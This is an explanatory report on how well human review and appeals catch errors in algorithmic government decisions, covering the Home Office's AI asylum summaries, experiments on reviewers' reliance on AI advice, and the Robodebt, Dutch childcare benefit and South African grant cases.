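
The second review is probably better at clearing summaries that the first specialist failed unfairly. It is less useful for finding faults the first specialist missed, because most summaries that passed never got a second review. So the true rate could be above 15% even if every second reviewer was right.

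It is unclear whether the sample was random. The Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", a term that can mean any kind of spot check. If the specialists picked long or complicated interviews, they would have found more failures than usual. They can't have drawn many from complaints by caseworkers, since the inbox for reporting bad summaries received only seven reports in four months. Until the Home Office explains how it chose the 203, the intervals in the table show only how much chance could have affected the result.

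In a reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office said a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency. The marking form's five criteria also include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not by itself fail a summary. A specialist might still call a badly incomplete summary "not useful", but one that was accurate and helpful could pass despite missing a decisive event.

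The Open Rights Group says the error rate is now higher than in the pilot. The reported figure is higher, but the two checks did not measure the same thing, because the pilot's 9% covered summaries with wrong or missing information. If the newer check counts fewer omissions as errors, the real gap may be wider than it looks. It is clearer that the faulty summaries were handled differently. In the pilot, specialists removed them before anyone used them.

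The organisation also says the Home Office checked just 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many it produced, so that figure rests on an estimate of about 70,000 cases over four months. If there were only 20,000 summaries, the share would be 1%. The share hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate, since a random sample of 203 would be almost as accurate for 70,000 summaries as for 20,000. But it matters a great deal for protecting claimants, because at a failure rate of 22%, even 20,000 summaries would include about 4,400 faulty ones, of which the specialists found 45.

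Asylum Policy Search gets even less checking. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it. By August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

When IPIC recommends a step, the caseworker can compare the recommendation with the person's file, which may contain errors but is separate from the recommendation. A summary, however, replaces part of the file. If two interviews differ only in a fact that summarising leaves out, their summaries could be identical, and even a careful, well-trained caseworker could not tell the interviews apart by reading the summaries.

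Johari (2026) also distinguishes search tools, which find existing passages, from generative models, which write new text. A generative model's training data and instructions shape that text, and the model compresses complicated testimony into a standard form. The result may read smoothly even where the testimony did not, so the reader loses the hesitations and odd details that might have prompted them to check the transcript.

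Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police detained her twice, but the summary mentions only one detention. The decision-maker later reads a letter from her doctor that refers to two. A decision-maker who remembers the transcript will see that the letter supports her account, but one who relies on the summary may think she has changed her story and doubt the rest of it. The omission would then have removed a piece of evidence and also made an honest claimant look unreliable.

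The remedy is to read the transcript, as the Home Office requires. A decision-maker who reads it first and uses the summary only as a reminder has a good chance of noticing the second detention. One who starts with the summary already has a version of events in mind and may skim the pages that seem to repeat it. The quality check Norris described would not reliably distinguish between the two, because it covers whether the decision-maker considered every document and, Illingworth reports, does not cover the summary itself.

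The claimant is best placed to notice an omission, because they know what happened and what they said about it. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but the Open Rights Group says they cannot see or correct the summary. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants about the use of AI. A refused claimant can appeal, but may spend the appeal arguing about a supposed inconsistency without knowing that it came from the summary.

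### The officials who are meant to catch the errors

The Home Office's case depends on trained decision-makers who have time to read. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives reasons to doubt that the department has enough of them. The inspection ended before the summary tool reached all caseworkers, so it is evidence about the people who now use the tool, not about the tool itself.

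Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. A December 2025 National Audit Office report noted significant or "fail" errors in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025, according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems. "Significant" and "fail" are the Home Office's own quality grades, so the figure is probably not independent confirmation.

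Tuckett concluded that managers had put the number of decisions ahead of their quality. About 84% of the decision-makers who answered a survey agreed. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when no main decision-making unit was meeting its quality target. In 2023, it had recruited more than 800 decision-makers without testing them for the skills the job needs. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of about 42%, and people typically left after 11 months.

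High turnover makes the summaries more tempting and more dangerous to rely on. An official who conducted an interview may remember the second detention even if the summary omits it. If that official leaves, the colleague who takes over the claim has only the documents, and the summary is the quickest to read.

Managers expected most asylum interviews to last about two hours, and more than 80% of surveyed decision-makers thought this was too short. In some files, inspectors found that interviewers had asked claimants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. Even an accurate summary of such an interview can lack information the decision-maker needs. The Home Office told the inspectors that it had allowed longer interviews since November 2024.

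The specialists who grade decisions also made mistakes. Senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck their gradings, and in the year to October 2025 they rated only 38% of the decision gradings as satisfactory. This weakens the pilot's finding that summaries did not affect decision quality, which relied on the same grading system. If the grading was as poor in 2024, the specialists could easily have missed a difference between the two groups.

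Officials made errors in granting asylum as well as in refusing it. When a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum, it found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were therefore likely to be wrong. Tuckett cautions that this was one limited exercise. Appeals would not have revealed these cases. The Home Office also learned little from appeals against refusals, because tribunals' findings did not regularly reach the officials who had made the decisions.

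Some improvements would be fairly easy to make. The tool could link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from, which would make false statements quick to check. Links would not reveal missing facts, so the Home Office could also send claimants the summary with the transcript and let them point out omissions. Some claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to do this properly, and it would add days to a process that ministers want to shorten. But a claimant who objected could cite the page of the transcript, and an official could check it in a few minutes.

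To measure the harm from omissions that nobody reports, the Home Office could give each claim in a random sample to two officials, one with the summary and the transcript and one with only the transcript. Officials often disagree about asylum claims anyway, so the Home Office would also need pairs in which neither official had the summary. If the first set of pairs disagreed clearly more often, the summaries would be changing decisions, and a third official could check the transcripts for what the summaries had left out.

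## Experiments on people who check algorithmic advice

An agency usually shows all its officials the same advice, so it can't tell what they would have decided without it. Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without advice, and compare different kinds of advice. Some have done this with people who make similar decisions for a living. Some participants accept bad advice, as the term "automation bias" suggests, but others ignore good advice.

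### Recruiters and lenders

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

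The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. About a third of them worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system, which used all six facts and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they were using.

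| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to lenders | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points if lenders had followed the advice | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums done by the people recruiters hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if recruiters had followed the advice | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Working alone, the professionals did no better than chance. Advice did not improve their results, because they used it so little. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

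The 45% override rate may mean that the professionals were thinking for themselves, and an organisation that judged its reviewers by that rate might conclude so, but their independence didn't help. The researchers had deliberately given them the same facts as the systems, so a professional who disagreed with a grade had no extra evidence to justify the disagreement, unlike the call workers in Allegheny County.

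The advice was probably not as good as the table suggests. The researchers trained the systems on the same 528 applicants and held none back for testing, so the advantage of following the advice might be smaller with new applicants.

The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Those working alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. With the generic system, male professionals came to favour men, while female professionals changed less. Professionals overall also chose Italians less often. They therefore adopted some of the system's bias, even though they rejected its strongest recommendations almost half the time.

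In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. They say people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But personal preferences influenced choices about equally with and without advice, so the systems did not make people more prejudiced. It seems more likely that the professionals mostly chose as they would have anyway and gave the grades a little weight.

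They also had little idea how they were using the advice. They rated the two systems as equally fair, despite knowing that one took gender and nationality into account. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others. The Home Office's interviews with users of its asylum summaries used the same kind of self-report.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

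People may follow bad advice because a machine gave it, or because it agrees with what they already believe, a tendency called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that research on AI in government needs to take such biases seriously. Their experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, tested the two explanations separately.

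In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than those told it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert.

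The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. Again they did not favour the algorithm over the expert, but this time they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but one experiment after the scandal can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between officials and the public.

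These experiments don't show that people give algorithms the right amount of weight. Someone who accepted every prediction from both humans and algorithms would treat the two alike without checking either. The comparison shows only that excessive deference, where it exists, may not be specific to algorithms.

An overall average can also conceal selective adherence. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 wrong refusals for majority applicants but only 15 of 50 for minority applicants, the overall catch rate is 50%. An agency that tests reviewers with planted errors should therefore put the same error in matched files that differ only in the applicant's apparent background.

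### Recommendations with written reasons

Reviewers often ask for explanations, and it seems reasonable that someone who knows why a system made a recommendation will judge it better. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

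Evaluators with AI screened entries better than those without it and were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. Adding written explanations increased agreement but did not further improve quality. There were signs that the explanations also led evaluators to reject unconventional entries with high potential more often. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the explanations persuaded some evaluators to go against the decisions of an expert panel.

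*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment, separated objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts, from subjective ones, which depended on their opinion. Reasons made no significant difference on the objective criteria. On the subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. The 72 experts were as susceptible as the 156 community screeners.

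A language model generates its recommendation and the text defending it by the same process, and that text can be fluent whether or not the recommendation is right. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its reasons sound convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. Convincing reasons then raise the chance that the system is right only from 80% to about 82%, so a reviewer who treats them as strong evidence will accept too many mistakes.

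Reasons are more useful when a reviewer can check them against the application, which is possible for a factual reason but not for a claim that an idea lacks originality. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override it, particularly if it had given reasons. These evaluators may have been suspicious from the start, so the clicking may not have caused the overrides.

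### Green's objection to human oversight

Laws and policies often rely on human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all three approaches assumed abilities that people mostly lack.

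The evidence he collected shows people wrongly accepting algorithmic advice and wrongly rejecting it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk assessments, typically by detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. He acknowledged that the Allegheny study of faulty scores had a more favourable result.

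Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt and shifts the blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system.

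He also points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, then ask those people to check the predictions. This is less of a problem if the reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't. A reviewer who is worse than the algorithm on average can still be useful, as long as they are right in some of the cases where it is wrong and can tell which cases those are.

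The second condition is hard to meet. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports tests on 1,886 items covering knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning over long texts and detecting deception. AI alone was right on 68.9% of the items. People were right and the AI was wrong on another 8.9%, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Choosing between them according to their confidence raised it to only 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9.

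Green proposed "institutional oversight", which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why the use was acceptable, how much discretion the decision needed and whether the algorithm was trustworthy. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would test them beforehand, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would also keep monitoring how staff used the system.

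Later evidence supports much of this. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that individual overseers did not prevent discrimination, and they too recommend moving from individual oversight to a wider system that monitors outcomes. The evaluators' experiment shows, however, that people with imperfect advice can still do better than people with none, which matters when the alternative to a flawed system is an official working alone.

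The proposal also has limits. A laboratory test that gave participants only the algorithm's inputs would probably have made Allegheny's screeners look useless, because it would have left out the phone call. Approval in advance, like an audit, also can't correct an individual file.

### Which remedies help reviewers catch mistakes

Making reviewers more suspicious is easy, but they will then reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. A useful remedy has to make reviewers better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and few experiments on remedies clearly show that improvement.

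One promising approach is to have people reach their own decision before they see the advice. Green cites an experiment with 199 participants in which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think harder. The designs required participants to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. They reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, so these would be hard to keep in place in an office.

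*Who Goes First?* (2022) reports a less encouraging result for deciding first. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The study was small, but the result is plausible because people tend to defend an answer they have committed to.

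Training has a weaker record, and Green reports that even explicit instructions to verify the system do not remove automation bias. However, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that in a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious prejudice. This result is useful if the aim is less discrimination, but it does not show whether participants became better at recognising bad recommendations or simply followed fewer of them.

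Changing what the system displays can help or hurt reviewers' performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. The four versions of the display included one with no AI help, one with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, and one with the important data marked in the patient's vital signs. AI made participants slightly better in some situations and much worse in others.

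An average over all cases would hide that bad advice harms decisions more than good advice helps them. If good advice improves a decision by one unit and bad advice worsens it by four, the advice does more good than harm only when it is right more than 80% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to test its staff on cases where the system is wrong, even if such cases are rare.

Making reviewers accountable for outcomes sounds like the obvious answer, but it becomes expensive as systems improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon on this problem. A simple version of the argument supposes that an employer pays a reviewer a bonus b for each file that turns out right. Checking a file costs the reviewer effort worth c, and the system is wrong with probability e. A reviewer who checks will fix any error and earn the bonus. One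 who doesn't check will still earn it whenever the system was right. Checking is therefore worth the trouble only if

b × e > c

If the effort of checking a file is worth $2 and the system is wrong in 10% of files, the bonus must be more than $20 a file to keep the reviewer checking. If the system improves and is wrong in only 1% of files, the bonus must be more than $200 a file.

Planting errors in the files could reduce that cost. If the employer plants about five errors in every 100 files and counts them towards the bonus, roughly 6% of files contain an error and the necessary bonus falls to about $33. This prediction comes from arithmetic and still needs testing in offices. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors and collect the bonus while still missing the real ones.

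On this evidence, making people think before they accept advice seems most likely to help them catch more wrong outputs, though deciding before seeing the advice can also lead them to disagree with it indiscriminately. Written reasons increased agreement without improving quality. Green also lists two safeguards that agencies already use but that researchers should evaluate: a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. Both could discourage justified overrides, as the approval rule in Allegheny County may have done.

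### Officials with a quota and years in the post

The recruiters and lenders made 12 choices each, and the competition evaluators made about 13 on average. An official may work with the same system for years and might learn where it tends to go wrong, which participants in a short experiment have no chance to do. The official might also stop checking its advice after seeing it be right several hundred times in a row.

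A quota makes every remedy harder to use. An official who spends 20 minutes on each file can finish 20 files in 400 minutes, but only 13 if deciding before seeing the advice adds ten minutes to each. Participants in an experiment can take the extra time without falling behind, but an official will do so only if managers lower the target. Otherwise, the official will probably enter a quick guess as a first answer and move on to the advice.

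Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment later gave interviews. They generally saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. An experiment can pay people for good choices, but it can't easily recreate workplace pressures such as a manager who dislikes delays or a colleague whose overrides led to trouble.

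Skill is the hardest thing to study in a short experiment. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising work that the AI now does. The professionals in these experiments had developed their skills elsewhere. An official who has never decided a case without a recommendation may have no such skills, and asking that official to decide before seeing the recommendation would then add a step but not much of a check.

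## Appeals against Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefit decisions

The experiments on recruiters, civil servants and evaluators left out the person affected by the decision. That person often has the best evidence that it is wrong, because they know such things as which months they worked or whether they paid the nursery. Adversarial review depends on these people objecting and on a judge who will consider their objections. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are good tests of adversarial review, because people in both countries could appeal throughout, yet the authorities made the same mistakes for years.

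Appeals can correct a faulty system only under four conditions. People must know about the decision and its basis. They must be able to contest it, which takes time, evidence and sometimes a lawyer. A judge independent of the agency must hear the appeal. The agency must then apply the result to everyone else in the same position.

The last condition makes more difference than it may seem to. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of appealing and winning. On average, only ten of them will get their money. But the chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. If the agency corrects every similar case as soon as one person wins, all 1,000 are almost certain to be paid. (This assumes that the appeals succeed or fail independently of each other, which was not true in the Netherlands.)

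### How income averaging created debts

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, took a person's income over a longer period from tax records and divided it evenly across fortnights. It then compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains. But the law based the benefit on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

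Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26, so it treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The calculation below uses a simplified version of the real rules, in which the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

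| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$5,850 |

Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. It fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also among the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. If they claimed only while they had no work, the error can only count against them, because averaging treats some of their wages from the rest of the year as income earned while they were claiming.

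Officials used to investigate a mismatch before raising a debt, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt skipped the investigation and at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. If they didn't, the department decided that they owed the money, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

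Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that income averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* (2024), say that people who got the letters did not know about the automation and assumed that someone had calculated and checked their debts. They therefore had good reason to believe the letters. Promising human review can have this side effect, because people who think an official has already looked for mistakes are less likely to look themselves. Other recipients could not reply because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt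 Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed from their records.

### Why losing at the tribunal changed nothing

Some people did appeal, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal gave them a merits review. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the department could not establish a debt by averaging. Other decisions followed the same reasoning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to the Cabinet didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that how officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save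 A$1.7 billion over five years.

The department accepted its losses in individual cases and continued to average everyone else's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, but those cases would have become public. At the first level, hearings were private, the applicant was the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, as Justice Kyrou explained in a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Outsiders therefore had almost no way to learn that the department kept losing on the same point.

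An agency concerned mainly with savings and publicity was better off losing individual cases quietly than appealing them. If 1% of the people with debts had appealed and won, and their debts were of average size, the department would have given up about A$18 million and could still have pursued the other A$1.745 billion. An appeal by the department would have put the whole amount at risk.

The department also failed at ordinary administration. The head of its appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). One person could not read them all, but her branch's roughly 40 staff could have shared the reading, at about 325 decisions each a year, or between one and two per working day. They could also have sent her only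 the decisions that rejected a method the department was using on thousands of other people.

The courts were harder for the department to ignore, but it still had some control over which cases reached judgment. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with no live dispute to decide. But in Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid. By then it had stopped relying on averaging alone.

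Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that most of the people harmed were targeted after early 2017, by which time it was apparent that the scheme was probably illegal. If the department had applied the first tribunal decisions to everyone, more than half of the victims might never have received a debt.

### Nine years from the first rulings to compensation

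A class action began in November 2019, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a more serious claim that certain senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the old settlement, and the government agreed to a new one.

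Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The Commonwealth will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. Because the parties settled, the court did not have to decide whether the officials had committed the alleged wrong.

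People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government took money from them on the basis of averaging alone, or took more than a proper recalculation would have justified. Most other eligible people can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. The Australian broadcaster SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme tried to collect.

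The new Robodebt settlement is a success for adversarial procedure, but mostly as compensation. It came after some people had died, and after a public inquiry with powers to obtain documents that the lawsuit had not uncovered. The settlement covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

### The Dutch risk model

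The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it gave each new application a risk score, using a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores.

The Dutch official knew that the model had selected the file but not which features had produced the score. They could ask the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment and look for something wrong, but they could not tell whether the score came from an implausible number of childcare hours or just from the kind of family that was applying. The call workers in Allegheny County also lacked an explanation for their score, but they had an allegation to assess, while the Dutch official had little to start from beyond the model's selection of the file.

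In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory because the office did not need nationality in that form to assess risk. It also found that the office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

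An individual appeal would have been a poor way to discover unequal checking by nationality. Suppose that 20% of applications have faulty paperwork, whatever the applicant's nationality. If officials check 5% of 1,000 applications from Dutch citizens and 20% of 1,000 from other people, they will find about 10 faulty applications in the first group and 40 in the second. A judge who examined any of those 50 files would see a real fault and have no reason to suspect that officials had checked one group at four times the rate of the other. If the model were then trained on those 50 results without adjusting for how many files officials had checked in each group, its results would appear to confirm that foreigners made more mistakes.

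Besides the model, the affair involved a separate anti-fraud team that investigated childcare agencies and sometimes treated all of an agency's clients as suspects. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of around 300 families, many with a migration background, who used one agency in Eindhoven, before establishing that each family had done something wrong.

### Courts that upheld full repayment

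The repayment rule made these checks ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the benefits office decided that they were entitled to nothing and demanded the entire year's benefit back.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, but the parents can prove payments of only €9,500. Under the strict rule, they would have to repay the whole €9,000 benefit. Under a proportional rule, they would keep 90% of the €9,500, or €8,550, and repay €450. Only the first demand is likely to push a low-income family into years of debt.

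Parents appealed, but for years the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld full repayment because it read the legislation as leaving the office no choice. On 23 October 2019, it ruled instead that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had shown they paid, and had to weigh the consequences for parents when deciding how much to recover. The court reinterpreted the law without waiting for parliament to amend it, so it could presumably have done so earlier. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the Division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

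The earlier judges had some reason to apply the rule strictly. Courts should be consistent, and judges who relax a rule because its results are harsh may be taking a decision that belongs to parliament, which had also demanded tough action on fraud. But these judges kept seeing families repay large sums over small shortfalls, which was unusually good evidence that the rule was out of proportion to its purpose.

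Parents also had trouble presenting their cases. The benefits office was slow to decide objections and did not always give parents or judges the complete file. In March 2017, after the Council of State ruled against the office in a case from the Eindhoven group, one of the office's own senior lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families, but it did not follow the advice. Something similar happened in Australia that month, but in the Dutch case the warning came from inside the agency as well as from the court.

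A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, was similarly critical of all three branches of the state in 2024. The Dutch courts were independent throughout, but independence alone could not protect the parents. Lower courts generally followed the Council of State, a practice that should have spread corrections but instead extended an error in its interpretation to every family in the same position.

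### Automated vetting of South African grants

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults of working age with little or no income. Applicants had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then compared their details with government databases and asked their banks how much money had come into their accounts that month. SASSA normally refused applicants if the amount was more than R624. If the two checks gave different results, SASSA relied on the bank's figure.

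Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts it as income, and SASSA refuses the grant. She can appeal online, but the regulations forbid her to submit any evidence she did not provide with her application, and the application form gave her no way to upload an explanation. Whoever hears the appeal will see the same R700 and have no added information that would justify disregarding it.

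In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled that both checks were unconstitutional in this form. He limited "income" to money received regularly from work, business or investments. He also required SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and removed the ban on new evidence by striking out the word "not" from the regulation. He found that the government could still lawfully ask applicants how they supported themselves.

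The Treasury had argued that a programme this large needs safeguards against fraud and error, and that a wider appeal could help people whom the checks excluded by mistake. The government conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow. The judge agreed that safeguards were needed but thought that waiting for an appeal would hurt people who were already going hungry. He also found that officials were using the checks to keep down the number of recipients. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

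The number of wrongful refusals is less certain. The court recorded a 2021 estimate that the checks falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. That estimate predates the 2022 rules and relied partly on the age of the unemployment data, so it doesn't measure errors in the later bank check. At the hearing of the government's appeal, the organisations that brought the case cited a 33% database error rate and said that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, 33 of every 100 appeals should have succeeded, but only one did. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but even a much lower error rate would be hard to reconcile with so few successful appeals.

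Unlike in most Robodebt appeals, two organisations challenged the rules themselves, in the public interest, rather than one person's refusal. A final victory would therefore apply to everyone at once, and the expense gives the government a strong reason to resist. The Treasury told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Damons, 2026). The judges asked whether online-only applications unfairly shut out people without phones or internet access, and reserved their decision. They had not given it by 25 November, 22 months after the first ruling (*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, Damons, 2026).

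### Where each appeal system broke down

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know of the decision and its basis | Partly met: letters arrived, but many did not know that a machine had averaged their income | Partly met: parents knew of the demand but not of the risk score | Not the main issue |
| They can contest it | Partly met: they needed old payslips | Largely failed: slow objections and incomplete files | Failed: no new evidence |
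| The judge is independent | Met: the tribunal rejected averaging | Met, but the highest court upheld full repayment until 2019 | Met in court, though internal appeals repeated the checks |
| The result reaches similar cases | Failed until late 2019 | Failed after the 2017 loss; the strict line reached everyone | On hold during the government's appeal |

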